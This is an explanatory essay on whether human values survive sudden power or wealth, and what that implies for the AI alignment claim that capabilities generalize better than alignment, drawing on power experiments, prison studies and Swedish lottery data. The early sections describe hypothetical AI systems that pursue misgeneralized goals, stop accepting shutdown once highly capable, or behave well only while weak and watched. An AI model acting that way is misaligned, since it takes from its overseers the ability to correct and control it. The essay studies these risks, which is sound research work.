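# How human values hold up under sudden power and changed circumstances, and what this shows about AI alignment

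## The claim about AI, and how human cases could bear on it

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Much of the worry in the field is that a system will behave well while it is weak, gain abilities far beyond those it had when its makers tested it, and then behave badly. Some researchers expect this because they think abilities carry over to new situations more reliably than good behaviour does. Human history may seem to support them, since people who suddenly gain power or money, or face circumstances nothing had prepared them for, often seem to keep their cunning but lose their scruples. Whether this really happens depends on exactly what the researchers claim, and so does the harder question of whether it would matter for machines.

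### How training works, and where it can fail

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour by hand. As Holden Karnofsky describes it in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022), a neural network, a large web of adjustable connections, starts in a random state and attempts some task. The training procedure then strengthens or weakens connections based on a signal of how well the attempt went. After enough attempts the network is good at the task, though nobody knows much about how it does it.

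This process produces two properties that are easy to confuse. Capability is how well a system can achieve its aims, and alignment is how closely those aims and its conduct match what its makers intended. Because training covers only a limited range of situations, it matters whether each property generalizes, meaning that it holds up in situations unlike those in training. Researchers call the move to such situations a distribution shift.

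David Thorstad (2026) recounts a small experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent in a simple game learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue keys for their own sake. When the experimenters put it where keys were plentiful, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. The agent could still move around and pick things up perfectly well, but its aim had been slightly wrong from the start, and this became apparent only in the new setting.

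### Why abilities might outlast good behaviour

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the best-known statements of the general claim in June 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that "capabilities generalize better than alignment". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky added the condition that this happens "once capabilities start to generalize far". The claim, called the thesis from here on, is therefore about systems that become very capable, and good behaviour in weak systems does not refute it.

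Soares illustrates the claim with an invented company called OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems in games and simulations. The systems pursue goals that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and give correct answers to moral dilemmas. Then one system's abilities begin to reach well beyond its training. Its training to think accurately still works, but its training to accept shutdown does not.

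Yudkowsky attributes the difference between the two lessons to feedback. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and its plans fail. In his phrase, reality "hits back". This happens in any environment, whatever the makers wanted, so experience keeps correcting the system's beliefs long after training has ended. It does not similarly correct an aim that matched the makers' wishes in the training cases but departs from them everywhere else. An agent that has learned to want keys, for example, gets what it wants in a room full of keys, so nothing there corrects its aim.

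Soares makes the same point about what training converges on. Systems can learn the same lessons about how to think well from many different tasks, just as people can learn the same arithmetic from many different piles of apples, so a wide range of systems should become competent. But what a system uses its competence for is "a free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls that parameter towards what people want. Soares also argues that competence erodes good behaviour. Almost any aim is easier for a system to achieve if it is still running, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown becomes harder to maintain as the system gets better at planning.

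Greater capability is also a distribution shift, because it gives a system options it never had. Yudkowsky and Soares return to this point in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers have to align a system before it is strong enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then hold in conditions that no safe test can reproduce. They compare this to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. The test would be poor because the townspeople are watching and can still beat Bob up and deny him the job, whereas a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament. Karnofsky uses *King Lear* for the same purpose, since Lear's two elder daughters flatter him while he is dividing up the kingdom and show their contempt once they have it.

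Other researchers think the asymmetry runs the opposite way. Steven Byrnes, who reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, summarizes their argument that it is usually easier to know what people want than to know how to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. A system that had absorbed such preferences could apply them to powers nobody yet has. Byrnes is only partly persuaded. He thinks the argument works if the system is motivated to act on those preferences, but considers it an open question whether that motivation would survive repeated changes in the system's ideas and options.

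Evidence from current AI systems is unlikely to settle this for everyone. Soares said in advance that he would give little weight to a model's skill at answering moral questions, and he conceded that his view has the "inconvenient property" of leaving sceptics unconvinced until it is too late. So both sides cite cases in which some other process produced a capable mind.

### Evolution, and the case of a single lifetime

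Soares and Yudkowsky rely on the case of human evolution, which Soares calls "the central analogy". In this analogy, natural selection corresponds to the trainer. It selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an individual and its relatives in passing on their genes. But the creatures it produced care about food and sex rather than inclusive genetic fitness, and in the ancestral environment pursuing those had much the same result. Then humans became clever enough to change their environment. Their abilities carried over to rocketry, but their behaviour diverged from the "aim" of the process that had shaped them, most obviously when they invented contraception. Yudkowsky stresses how late this happened. He places farming around 40,000 years into a 50,000-year run of human advance, and even then the break came only later, during a rapid burst of new technology that included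 contraception, when many old regularities failed at once.

The argument from powerful people has a different structure from the argument from evolution, although the two often appear together. It concerns one person within one lifetime. Upbringing plays the role of training, as do the praise, gossip, law and threat of dismissal that continue to shape adults. This training produces a conscience, or at least a habit of decent conduct, and the distribution shift is gaining a throne or winning the lottery. The first commenter under Soares's essay asked whether raising a child might count as a real example of developing intelligence, and Byrnes also finds learning within a lifetime a closer match to AI training than evolution is.

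Power matters here because of how it affects the trainer. Power means control over outcomes that matter to other people, who can do little to stop it. It is not the same as capability, since even a dim heir to an absolute monarchy has a great deal of power. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain unconstrained by the social norms and institutions that bind people. A person who gains great power also becomes less constrained by them.

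This single-lifetime argument has no standard statement. It appears in scattered essays, the comments beneath them and asides that contradict each other. The philosophical paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers what would happen if a few people controlled an AI system able to dominate humanity, and remarks that plausibly no human deserves to be trusted with that much power. Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from humans. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He sometimes compromises on these values but would not abandon them for a large gain, and he thinks most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing. He adds that as AI systems grow more capable and encounter more kinds of environment, the problem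 of their aims going astray should become less common, "much as it does in humans".

Neither remark is strong evidence. Thorstad is predicting how he would behave without sanctions, but he has always lived under them. The paper generalizes without giving cases. Better evidence has to come from the cases themselves, which are hard to interpret because bad conduct by powerful people has several possible causes.

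### Five explanations of bad conduct by the powerful

The usual starting point is Lord Acton's remark of 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. In *Does power corrupt?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works on risks from advanced AI, offers a rival saying, "the corrupt gain power." Cotra's example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whom a New York jury convicted of fraud in 2023. Cotra thinks he had the same double-or-nothing outlook before and after he made his billions, and that power changed him very little. On this view, very powerful people are disproportionately those who badly wanted power and would give up norms, decency and their own comfort to get it.

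The two sayings imply nearly opposite advice for well-meaning people. They should avoid power if it corrupts, but seek it if corrupt people merely tend to win it, to make up for those people. Cotra suspects that corrupt people gaining power is the more robust pattern, but offers this as an impression, under the subtitle "It's hard to tell", and notes that there are few clear examples of people who sought power specifically to do good.

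Read literally, Acton's saying describes value change, in which a person comes to care about different things or to weigh them differently. Cotra's alternative is selection, in which people with certain values are more likely to seek, win or keep power, even if nobody's values change. Three other explanations compete with these.

One is revelation. The values stay as they were, but new options or weaker sanctions let them show. Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, is its best-known advocate. "Power reveals", he says in Carnegie Corporation's *Grants in Action* (2015): once a man can do whatever he wants, others can see what he wanted. Caro's illustration is a favourable one. As a young man Johnson taught poor and hungry children at a Mexican-American school, and by his own account dreamed of having the power to help them. Forty-seven days after Kennedy's assassination made him president,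 he announced the War on Poverty. Lear's daughters are the unfavourable version, since presumably they despised their father all along. (If evolution gave people a latent readiness to exploit power, as some accounts have it, conduct that looks like a change of character would belong here too.)

A separate factor is the pressure of the position, which brings threats, rivals or duties that would push most holders towards the same conduct, whatever they were like. Cotra allows for this, noting that people may need to do harmful things to get and keep power. A reader's comment under the essay describes a subtler form, in which someone who sought influence for a good purpose keeps saving it for a more important moment that never comes.

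Powerful people can also do harm unintentionally because they have bad information. People who want favours from them flatter them and conceal things. This is a failure of knowledge, which is close to the reverse of what the thesis predicts.

These explanations are not equally relevant to AI. Revelation is closer than value change to what Soares and Yudkowsky fear, because in their account the system never had the intended aim, only something that produced the same conduct in training. Selection doesn't support the thesis, since nobody's values failed to carry over. Pressure of the position supports it little, except to the extent that it shows decent values were too weak to resist.

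### Why conduct alone settles so little

Suppose a person can gain 100 by an act that costs other people 150. The person cares about others somewhat and counts each unit of their loss as 0.3 of a unit of his own. There is also a 0.7 chance of getting caught, with a penalty of 100. The act is then worth

100 − (0.3 × 150) − (0.7 × 100) = 100 − 45 − 70 = −15,

and the person abstains. Now let him rise to high office and commit the act. Perhaps the office has coarsened him, so that he weighs others at only 0.1. The total becomes 100 − 15 − 70 = +15. Or perhaps he cares exactly as much as before but controls the police, and the chance of a penalty has dropped to 0.2. The total is then 100 − 45 − 20 = +35. The first story is value change and the second is revelation, and an observer who sees only the act cannot tell which occurred.

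The remaining causes lead him to the same act as easily. If flatterers have convinced him that it costs others 30 rather than 150, he values it at +21. If a rival will take 20 from him unless he goes ahead, abstaining is worth −20 and the act is still worth −15, so he acts even though his values, his information and the chance of punishment are unchanged. This calculation is crude because real people follow rules and loyalties that no single weight captures, and they care about some people far more than others.

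Selection can make ruthless people more common at the top than in the population without changing anyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ruthless, and 5% of them reach the top, compared with 1% of the others. Five ruthless people and nine others get there, so about 36% of those at the top are ruthless, compared with 10% of the population. If reaching the top takes two promotions, each with the same fivefold advantage, the share rises to about 74%.

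This arithmetic also complicates Cotra's advice. Another commenter under Cotra's essay points out that people do not know themselves perfectly. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that they are a bad person may conclude that seeking power is worth the risk. But if bad people are much more likely to succeed, the chance that this person is bad, given that they have gained power, is more like 30 to 50%. Selection alone could therefore give a well-meaning person a reason to hold back, even if power does not corrupt.

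### What a good case needs

Most famous stories about power are weak evidence because nobody knows what the person was like beforehand. A useful case has a record made before the change. Johnson was already president when he recalled what he had dreamed of as a young teacher, so his account is not such a record. A successful rebel's friends and enemies both have reasons to rewrite his youth. If an early record shows the same ruthlessness at thirty as at sixty, that counts against the claim that the person's values changed.

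A before-and-after record doesn't show how people would have changed without power. People grow older and lose friends, and wars harden people whether or not they hold office. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, ideally people who wanted the same thing and just missed it. Natural experiments provide one through real events, such as a lottery or a very close election, that assign people to groups almost at random. Across many elections, narrow winners and narrow losers should be about equally ambitious and ruthless, so a later difference between them is hard to attribute to selection. It could still come from looser sanctions or the demands of office, which winners acquire along with power.

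To study those, a case must measure values as well as conduct. In the example above, a second choice would be enough. Suppose the official is offered 20 for an act that leaves others 100 worse off, with no possibility of punishment. If he still weighs others at 0.3, he refuses, because 20 − 30 is −10. If the weight has fallen to 0.1, he accepts, because 20 − 10 is +10. Experimenters can build a choice like that in a laboratory. Historians have to search the archives for the nearest equivalent, which is what someone did in secret, at real personal sacrifice, or to people who could never have reciprocated, both before and after the rise to power.

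## Experiments that give people power

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who gets power, which rules out selection. If coin tosses make some students bosses and others advisers, any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the power or from something that came with it. Psychologists have run hundreds of such experiments over half a century.

### Kipnis's supervisors

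The American psychologist David Kipnis published the pioneering experiment, *Does Power Corrupt?*, in 1972. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), 28 business students each supervised workers in a simulated company. Half could raise pay, cut it or transfer workers, while the others could only use persuasion. The workers were fictitious, and Kipnis had fixed their output figures in advance, so all the supervisors were judging the same performance.

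The supervisors with powers made 198 attempts to influence a worker, and only 32 of these (16%) relied on persuasion. The other supervisors relied on persuasion every time, but they had no other means. Afterwards, the supervisors with powers gave the workers lower ratings, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the lower their opinion of that worker. They were also only about a third as likely as the other supervisors to credit a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation, and tended to attribute it to pay or some other outside cause. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet the worker over a coffee or a coke, five of the 14 supervisors with powers (35%) said yes, compared with 11 of the 14 without (79%).

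Much of this could be a change in beliefs rather than in values. A supervisor who offers a raise and then sees good output has some reason to credit the raise, while one who could only offer encouragement has more reason to credit the worker. A worker who seems to need constant prodding earns less respect and is less appealing company, so a decent person could come to look down on subordinates without ever deciding to care less about them.

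MacLellan tried to repeat the experiment with seven students, who sent emails to fictitious people solving Sudoku puzzles. The students threatened punishment in only two of 28 messages, which MacLellan took as a sign that norms of management had changed. But every student with powers also offered a two-dollar raise, which MacLellan left out of the count and Kipnis would presumably have counted as using power. The sample was also too small to settle the question.

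### Approach and inhibition

Most later research draws on a theory from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's *Power, Approach and Inhibition* (2000), a working paper that became an influential journal article in 2003. The theory builds on two motivational systems that psychologists had already proposed. According to Guinote and Chen's *Power as Active Self* (2018), rewards such as food or sex normally activate the behavioural approach system, while the behavioural inhibition system is an alarm that responds to threats and punishment.

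Keltner and colleagues reason that powerful people have more rewards within reach and fewer people able to interfere with them, so their approach system is more active. This should make them feel better, notice rewards more, think more quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint. People without power face more threats and constraints, so their inhibition system is more active. This should make them feel worse, watch for danger, pay attention to what others want, reason more carefully and hold back.

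No one in this sequence acquires new values. The loss of restraint fits the idea that power reveals existing values, but the change in attention is harder to classify. A servant studies the master's moods because his livelihood depends on them, and he loses that reason if he becomes the master. Someone who has stopped noticing what others want will act as though they count for less, while believing that he cares as much as ever.

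Some evidence for this comes from outside the laboratory. Guinote and Chen describe a study in which hotel managers spent less time than their subordinates reading about the personal attributes of simulated job candidates, as opposed to information that fitted ethnic stereotypes. But powerful people attend closely to those who are useful for their goals. In an experiment by Overbeck and Park, which MacLellan recounts, students playing professors remembered more of an email exchange than those playing students did.

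*How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) revises the theory to account for such findings. It argues that power intensifies the pursuit of goals rather than the appetite for pleasure, and that powerful people set firmer priorities, regulate themselves better and ignore what is irrelevant to the task. If this is right, power makes people more effective at pursuing their goals but also makes them overlook people who have no part in those goals. This is a faint human parallel to the thesis, although the effectiveness comes from concentration rather than from any new ability.

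The largest test of the theory is a meta-analysis by Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, which pooled 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants in all. They found good support for the theory's predictions about attention, thinking, feeling and behaviour. The support was stronger for its predictions about approach than for those about inhibition. For instance, power increased people's attention to rewards more than it reduced their attention to threats.

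Sabey and colleagues also asked what connects power to behaviour, and found that feelings accounted for more of the effect than attention or styles of thinking did. In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder*, Sabey explains that people with power tended to feel more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without it felt more fear, nervousness and distress. These feelings then went with bold or cautious behaviour. As Sabey puts it, "we feel more than we think". This fits the theory's starting point, since a cheerful person with little to fear can act boldly without any new reasoning. However, pooled correlations cannot establish the order of events, and acting boldly may also put people in a good mood. If the finding holds, powerful people may behave badly just because they no longer feel the nervousness that used to restrain them, without having argued themselves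 out of their principles.

Bold behaviour can also be good. Sabey found that powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more prone to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey writes that "power is like caffeine" because it strengthens whatever would normally be there.

### Holding power and feeling powerful

In a smaller meta-analysis in Chinese, *权力接近−抑制行为理论* ("The approach-inhibition behaviour theory of power"), Wei and Jiao (2025) pooled 261 effect sizes from 154 papers. They divided bold, or "approach", behaviour into beneficial acts, such as speaking up, innovating and sharing knowledge, and harmful ones, such as cheating, aggression and corruption. Power had a correlation of 0.21 with beneficial behaviour and 0.19 with harmful behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

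A correlation of 0.19 means that differences in power account for less than 4% of the variation in harmful conduct. This figure is an average, and results vary widely between studies. Wei and Jiao estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.17 and +0.51 in 80% of settings, so in some ordinary circumstances more powerful people behave better than less powerful ones.

Wei and Jiao's main contribution is to separate two things that other researchers often treat as one. A person may hold power, in the sense of having a high rank or controlling resources, or may feel powerful. The two had a correlation of only 0.42 with each other, and they related to behaviour differently:

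| | Approach behaviour | Inhibited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Holding power | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Feeling powerful | +0.23 | −0.16 |

Feeling powerful goes with less inhibited behaviour, as the theory predicts, but holding power goes with slightly more. Wei and Jiao explain this by splitting the effect of high rank in two. High rank makes people feel powerful, which lowers inhibited behaviour by 0.09. Apart from this, high rank raises inhibited behaviour by 0.17, for a total effect of about +0.08. They suggest that some people in high positions do not notice their power, so they feel powerless and act accordingly.

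Wei and Jiao count helping, donating and altruism as inhibited behaviour, along with silence and withdrawal. Another explanation that seems at least as good is that high positions bring duties to other people, so what looks like inhibition may partly be people doing their jobs. Sabey instead lists helping among the things that power amplifies, so the two meta-analyses partly disagree about what the theory predicts.

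The surprising result also rests on only five effect sizes and 2,708 people. Wei and Jiao classed role-playing experiments and exercises in remembering power as studies of *feeling* powerful, while their measures of *holding* power were mostly ranks and positions in real organizations. Their comparison is therefore partly between laboratories, where power is assigned by chance, and workplaces, where selection can affect who gets it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that students who feel powerful for five minutes in a laboratory behave like people who rule a country.

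### Leaders who could take more

Some experiments give people real control over other people's money. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two such experiments, both with Swiss business students. In the first, 162 randomly chosen students became leaders, and each made one anonymous decision about pay. A leader with one follower could keep the default, which gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could also give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 at a cost of 180 to the follower. Whenever leaders took more, followers lost more than the leaders gained.

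Bendahan and colleagues increased power in two ways, by giving leaders three followers instead of one and by adding the fourth option. Both made leaders more likely to take extra money at the followers' expense:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

These effects are large for such a small change in circumstances. Bendahan and colleagues explain them with a simple model, in which a leader values money but feels discomfort for every unit taken beyond what social norms allow. They assume that power reduces this discomfort. That would be a change in the leader's values, or at least in how strongly the leader feels them.

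But leaders with fixed values could produce much the same results. Suppose that breaking the norm feels as bad to a leader as losing 100 points. This leader turns down an extra 50 points and accepts an extra 150, so adding the fourth option changes the leader's behavior without changing their values. Fixed values could also explain why the number of followers matters. The total loss was the same for one follower or three, so when a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60 but each of three followers lost only 20. A leader may be unwilling to impose a large loss on one person but willing to impose small losses on three.

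The second experiment followed leaders over time and compared their conduct with a standard they had stated themselves. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked the students what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default option, 16% the generous one and 3% the selfish one. The researchers announced these results to everyone. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. All began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 leaders picked at random got two more followers, and in the third they also got a far more lucrative selfish option. Leaders earned $59 on average and as much as $98.

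Among the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third, while for low-power leaders it stayed at about 14%. The clear increase came in the third stage, when the larger temptation appeared. Extra followers alone had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

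Even among the low-power leaders, who had a single follower and no increase in power, more than half broke their own stated standard at least once. They still had complete control over that follower's pay, which was apparently enough for many of them to act against what they had said.

Bendahan and colleagues had also measured the leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks earlier. More honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty gave no detectable protection against the effect of added power. This is the experiment's most relevant result for the thesis, because a trait that predicted good conduct in the original situation did not make conduct more robust when the situation changed. With 168 leaders, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest protective effect. The effect of power did vary with testosterone, and was more than twice as strong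 in leaders whose natural level was high as in those whose level was low.

People's stated principles can also change. According to an abstract quoted in the forum post *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, Rustichini and Villeval (2012) asked people what would be fair in three economic games. A week later the same people played the games for money, and then answered the questions about fairness again. They had adjusted their principles to fit the game, their role in it and the choices they had made. Few other experiments come this close to observing value change, although people may have been making excuses for their choices rather than coming to believe something new.

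### Whether power brings out what is already there

The effects of power may depend on who has it. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh tested this in 2001 by comparing communal people, who tend to feel responsible for others, with exchange-minded people, who tend to give in order to get. As MacLellan recounts, they asked students to divide a set of tasks between themselves and participants who were not there. In a position of power, the exchange-minded students left more of the work to the absent participants, while the communal students took on more themselves.

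*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern for moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more self-interested behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one.

These results support the view that power reveals character over the view that it corrupts, and they count against any claim that decent values generally fail under power. For some people, power seems to make good conduct more likely. However, these results are hard to reconcile with Bendahan's finding about honesty. One possible reason is the size of the temptation, since doing a few extra exercises is a much smaller sacrifice than passing up a tripled gain in every round. Another is that a person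 can value honesty without feeling responsible for other people's income.

Guinote and Chen think power magnifies the "active self", the part of a person's self-image that is most prominent at the moment. They doubt that it exposes one fixed, true self. Which part is most prominent depends on lasting traits but also on the role, the task and the surroundings. Someone who is generous at home and competitive at work may become more so in each setting after a promotion. If so, power reveals something real about people, but an observer who sees them in only one setting could still be wrong about what they would do in another.

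A promotion gives people both influence over others and control over their own lives, and the two may have opposite effects. In three surveys of nearly 1,800 people in Poland and the United States, people who felt they had more power over others reported more verbal aggression and more willingness to exploit people. Those who felt in control of their own lives generally reported less, once the researchers allowed for the overlap between the two feelings.

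In the last survey, of 557 Polish employees, top managers were hardly more exploitative than ordinary staff, scoring 3.17 against 3.01 on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, two effects largely cancelled out. Compared with a low-level job, a top job raised antisocial tendencies by 0.42 through power over others and lowered them by 0.27 through control over one's own life. The employees described themselves at one moment, so aggressive people may just be more inclined to think they have power over others. If the pattern is real, though, it would help explain why studies of high rank disagree so often.

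### Two mock prisons

The best-known evidence that power corrupts ordinary people is also some of the weakest. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a makeshift prison in a basement at Stanford University. According to MacLellan, the guards made prisoners do push-ups, refused to let them use the toilet and forced them to sleep on concrete. Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days. The usual interpretation is that the role of guard was enough to make normal young men cruel.

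For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier examined the archives and interviewed 15 of the participants. He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and had not told them that they were subjects of the study too. Much of the regime came from a mock prison that some of Zimbardo's students had run three months before. The experimenters collected their data in an incomplete and biased way, and the participants were almost never completely immersed in their roles. A guard who bullies prisoners because a professor wants him to, for the sake of science, is more like the subjects of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments than like someone corrupted by power. The study also had no second prison with different instructions for comparison.

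In December 2001, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a prison study that the BBC filmed and later broadcast. They divided 15 men into guards and prisoners and gave the guards better conditions and ways to punish, but did not tell them to be harsh. Several guards were uneasy about using their authority, and the guards could not agree on how to use it. The prisoners grew more united and eventually broke out, ending the guards' rule. Guards and prisoners then set up a self-governing commune. When the commune also began to fail, some of the men planned a new and much harsher regime with themselves in charge, and the researchers ended the study early.

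Reicher and Haslam concluded that people given a powerful role act on it only if they identify with the group that holds it. The television cameras may have restrained the guards, as Zimbardo objected, and a single group of 15 men is weak evidence about people in general. But the study undermines the idea that a uniform and a set of keys are enough to make someone take on the role. The men who proposed tyranny did so after two other arrangements had broken down, which suggests that disorder contributed to its appeal.

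### How far to trust the experiments

Many experiments on power give participants no actual power. Guinote describes a common method in which some participants recall an occasion when they had power over someone, while others recall a time they were powerless or a neutral event. Other experimenters have told participants that their opinion of internship applicants will count for 30% of the final decision. Bendahan and colleagues object that imagining power is different from having it when making a choice, and that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Even in their own experiment, leaders had power for only 15 decisions and were overseen by a university. Experimenters also cannot give participants a ruler's means of coercion, such as a secret police.

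A few researchers have run experiments closer to real life, some of them on elected politicians. Foulk's *Being the boss* describes a study of 108 managers over ten workdays. On half of those days, the managers did an exercise that made them feel powerful, and on the other half they did a neutral one. The results largely fit Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt. Because the study compared each manager across days, neither selection nor personality can explain the difference. But the managers' actual authority was the same every day, so this study too tested the effect of feeling powerful.

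Some well-known results have also failed when repeated. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had recalled having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, as if they had stopped taking other people's point of view. The large project *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated the experiment at about 20 universities and online and found essentially no effect. A larger repetition in 2015 also failed to support claims that standing in an expansive "power pose" changes people's hormones and appetite for risk. These failures weaken the case that a brief reminder of power changes how people see others, but they do not affect the experiments with real money. They do weaken the meta-analyses, because pooling studies does not remove a flaw that they share.

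A subtler problem is that many studies lack a neutral comparison group. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies. Of these, 64% compared powerful people only with powerless ones, 18% compared powerful people only with a neutral group, and 17% compared all three. If a study without a neutral group finds that powerful people take more risks, researchers cannot tell whether power made them bolder or powerlessness made the others more timid. More than half the time, researchers still credited such differences to high power.

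In two experiments, Schaerer and colleagues found that powerless people took less action than powerful ones but were just as likely to treat others as means to an end. They had predicted this, reasoning that any unequal relationship encourages people on both sides to think about what they can get out of it. If they are right, some of the apparent corrupting effect of power comes from inequality, and a study that compares only powerful people with powerless ones cannot detect this.

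## Lottery winners and heirs

Researchers can follow people who suddenly become wealthy for decades after their circumstances change, which they can't do in a laboratory. Lotteries are also good natural experiments, because chance alone decides who wins among players with the same number of tickets in the same draw.

People who buy fifty lottery tickets a month win more often than people who buy one, and they may also be bolder or fonder of money. Researchers who do not know how many tickets each player held can mistake these traits for effects of winning.

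### How the Swedish studies work

A group of Swedish and American researchers dealt with this problem by linking the records of four Swedish lotteries to government registers. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study politics and moral attitudes. They cover more than 400,000 people, who won about a billion dollars in total.

The matching differs by lottery. In Kombi, a monthly subscription lottery, the researchers matched each person who had won more than a million kronor (about $145,000) with up to 100 players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets that month but had won nothing. In Triss, a scratch-card game, some winners go on a television show and scratch a second ticket for a prize of $7,000 to $700,000. Buying more cards improves a player's chance of reaching the show but does not affect the second ticket, so the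 researchers could compare winners of large prizes with winners of small ones from the same year. They did the same for Triss players who won a monthly income lasting 10 to 50 years. The fourth lottery was a kind of savings account that paid prizes, and the researchers matched its winners by draw and, where it affected the prize, by account balance. Within the matched groups, a player's age, income, education and earlier voting did not predict the size of the prize, as expected if chance decided it.

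In autumn 2016 the national statistics office sent a questionnaire to some of the Kombi and Triss players, with a covering letter that did not mention lotteries. About 69% replied, giving 3,362 responses. The respondents had played 5 to 22 years earlier and had won $277 million in all. The results depend almost entirely on the 662 prizes above $100,000.

### Votes, candidacies and taxes

Winning did not draw people into politics. The richest Swedes are almost six times as likely as the poorest to stand for office. But for each $100,000 of prize money, winners were 0.06 percentage points less likely to become candidates, against an average of 2.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Turnout rose by 0.1 points in national elections, where about 91% of the players voted, and fell by 0.6 points in European ones, where 54% did. Chance could explain both changes. The winners' children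 grew up to be no more politically active than other children. *Do the rich ditch politics?* (2025), a comparison of identical Swedish twins, also found no detectable effect of wealth on voting.

Running for office is the closest measure of a desire for power in these records. If money created that desire, winners of large prizes should have run more often than winners of small ones, although Swedish parties choose their candidates and may have turned some winners away.

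The survey results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Each figure below is the change per $100,000 won, and a positive number means a move towards views that suit or flatter the rich. The ranges, calculated from the published margins of error, cover the effects compatible with the data at the usual 95% level.

| | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | +0.044 | +0.013 to +0.075 |
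| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | −0.032 to +0.030 |
| Placing oneself on the right | +0.022 | −0.007 to +0.051 |
| Belief that hard work brings success | −0.028 | −0.063 to +0.007 |
| Self-serving moral attitudes | +0.005 | −0.024 to +0.034 |

Only the change in views on capital taxes is too large to attribute to chance. Sweden had abolished its taxes on inheritance, wealth and residential property between 2005 and 2008, and politicians were still discussing whether to bring them back. Large winners supported bringing them back less than small winners did, especially the wealth tax, which under the old rules could have cost someone with an extra $100,000 about $800 a year. Even Kombi players, who lean left because a company owned by the Social Democratic Party runs the lottery, turned against these taxes.

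This looks like a change in interests rather than in values. A winner can care about other people as much as before and still dislike a tax that now applies to him. If winners had come to care less about the poor, they should also have turned against redistribution in general, and they did not. Nor did they start to credit success to hard work, as people might if they wanted to feel that they deserved their money. A lottery win may be unlikely to produce that belief because it is so clearly luck, though Brännlund and colleagues note that earlier studies of squatters who received land titles and of an Ethiopian housing lottery did find such a shift. Large winners also favoured a six-hour working day more than their other views would predict. It is a left-wing proposal, but it suits people who want to work less.

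The effect on tax views also seems to fade as winners spend the money. After ten years, only about 20% of a lump-sum prize still showed up in the official wealth register. For someone who had just won, the estimated effect is 0.108 per $100,000, more than twice the average. Fading would suggest that the prize changed winners' interests rather than their values, since a change in values should outlast the money. But the evidence for fading is only suggestive, because a trend this strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time.

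### How large a moral change could have gone unnoticed

The researchers measured moral values using seven questions about whether it is ever defensible to claim sick pay while healthy, dodge fares, evade tax, buy services on the black market, pay for sex, speed or drive drunk. They wanted to test a theory that people who can suddenly afford more vices come to judge those vices more leniently.

They found no sign of this. At the upper end of the range, $100,000 would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile of leniency. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, $500,000 would move that person to about the 57th. A large and lasting moral decline is therefore unlikely, at least on the questions in this survey.

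However, the index is less sensitive to a general loosening of morals. The researchers counted leniency about benefit fraud and fare dodging in the opposite direction, because rich people have less use for those acts. If a winner became one point more lenient about all seven acts, the index would rise by only three points, because five of the changes would raise it and two would lower it.

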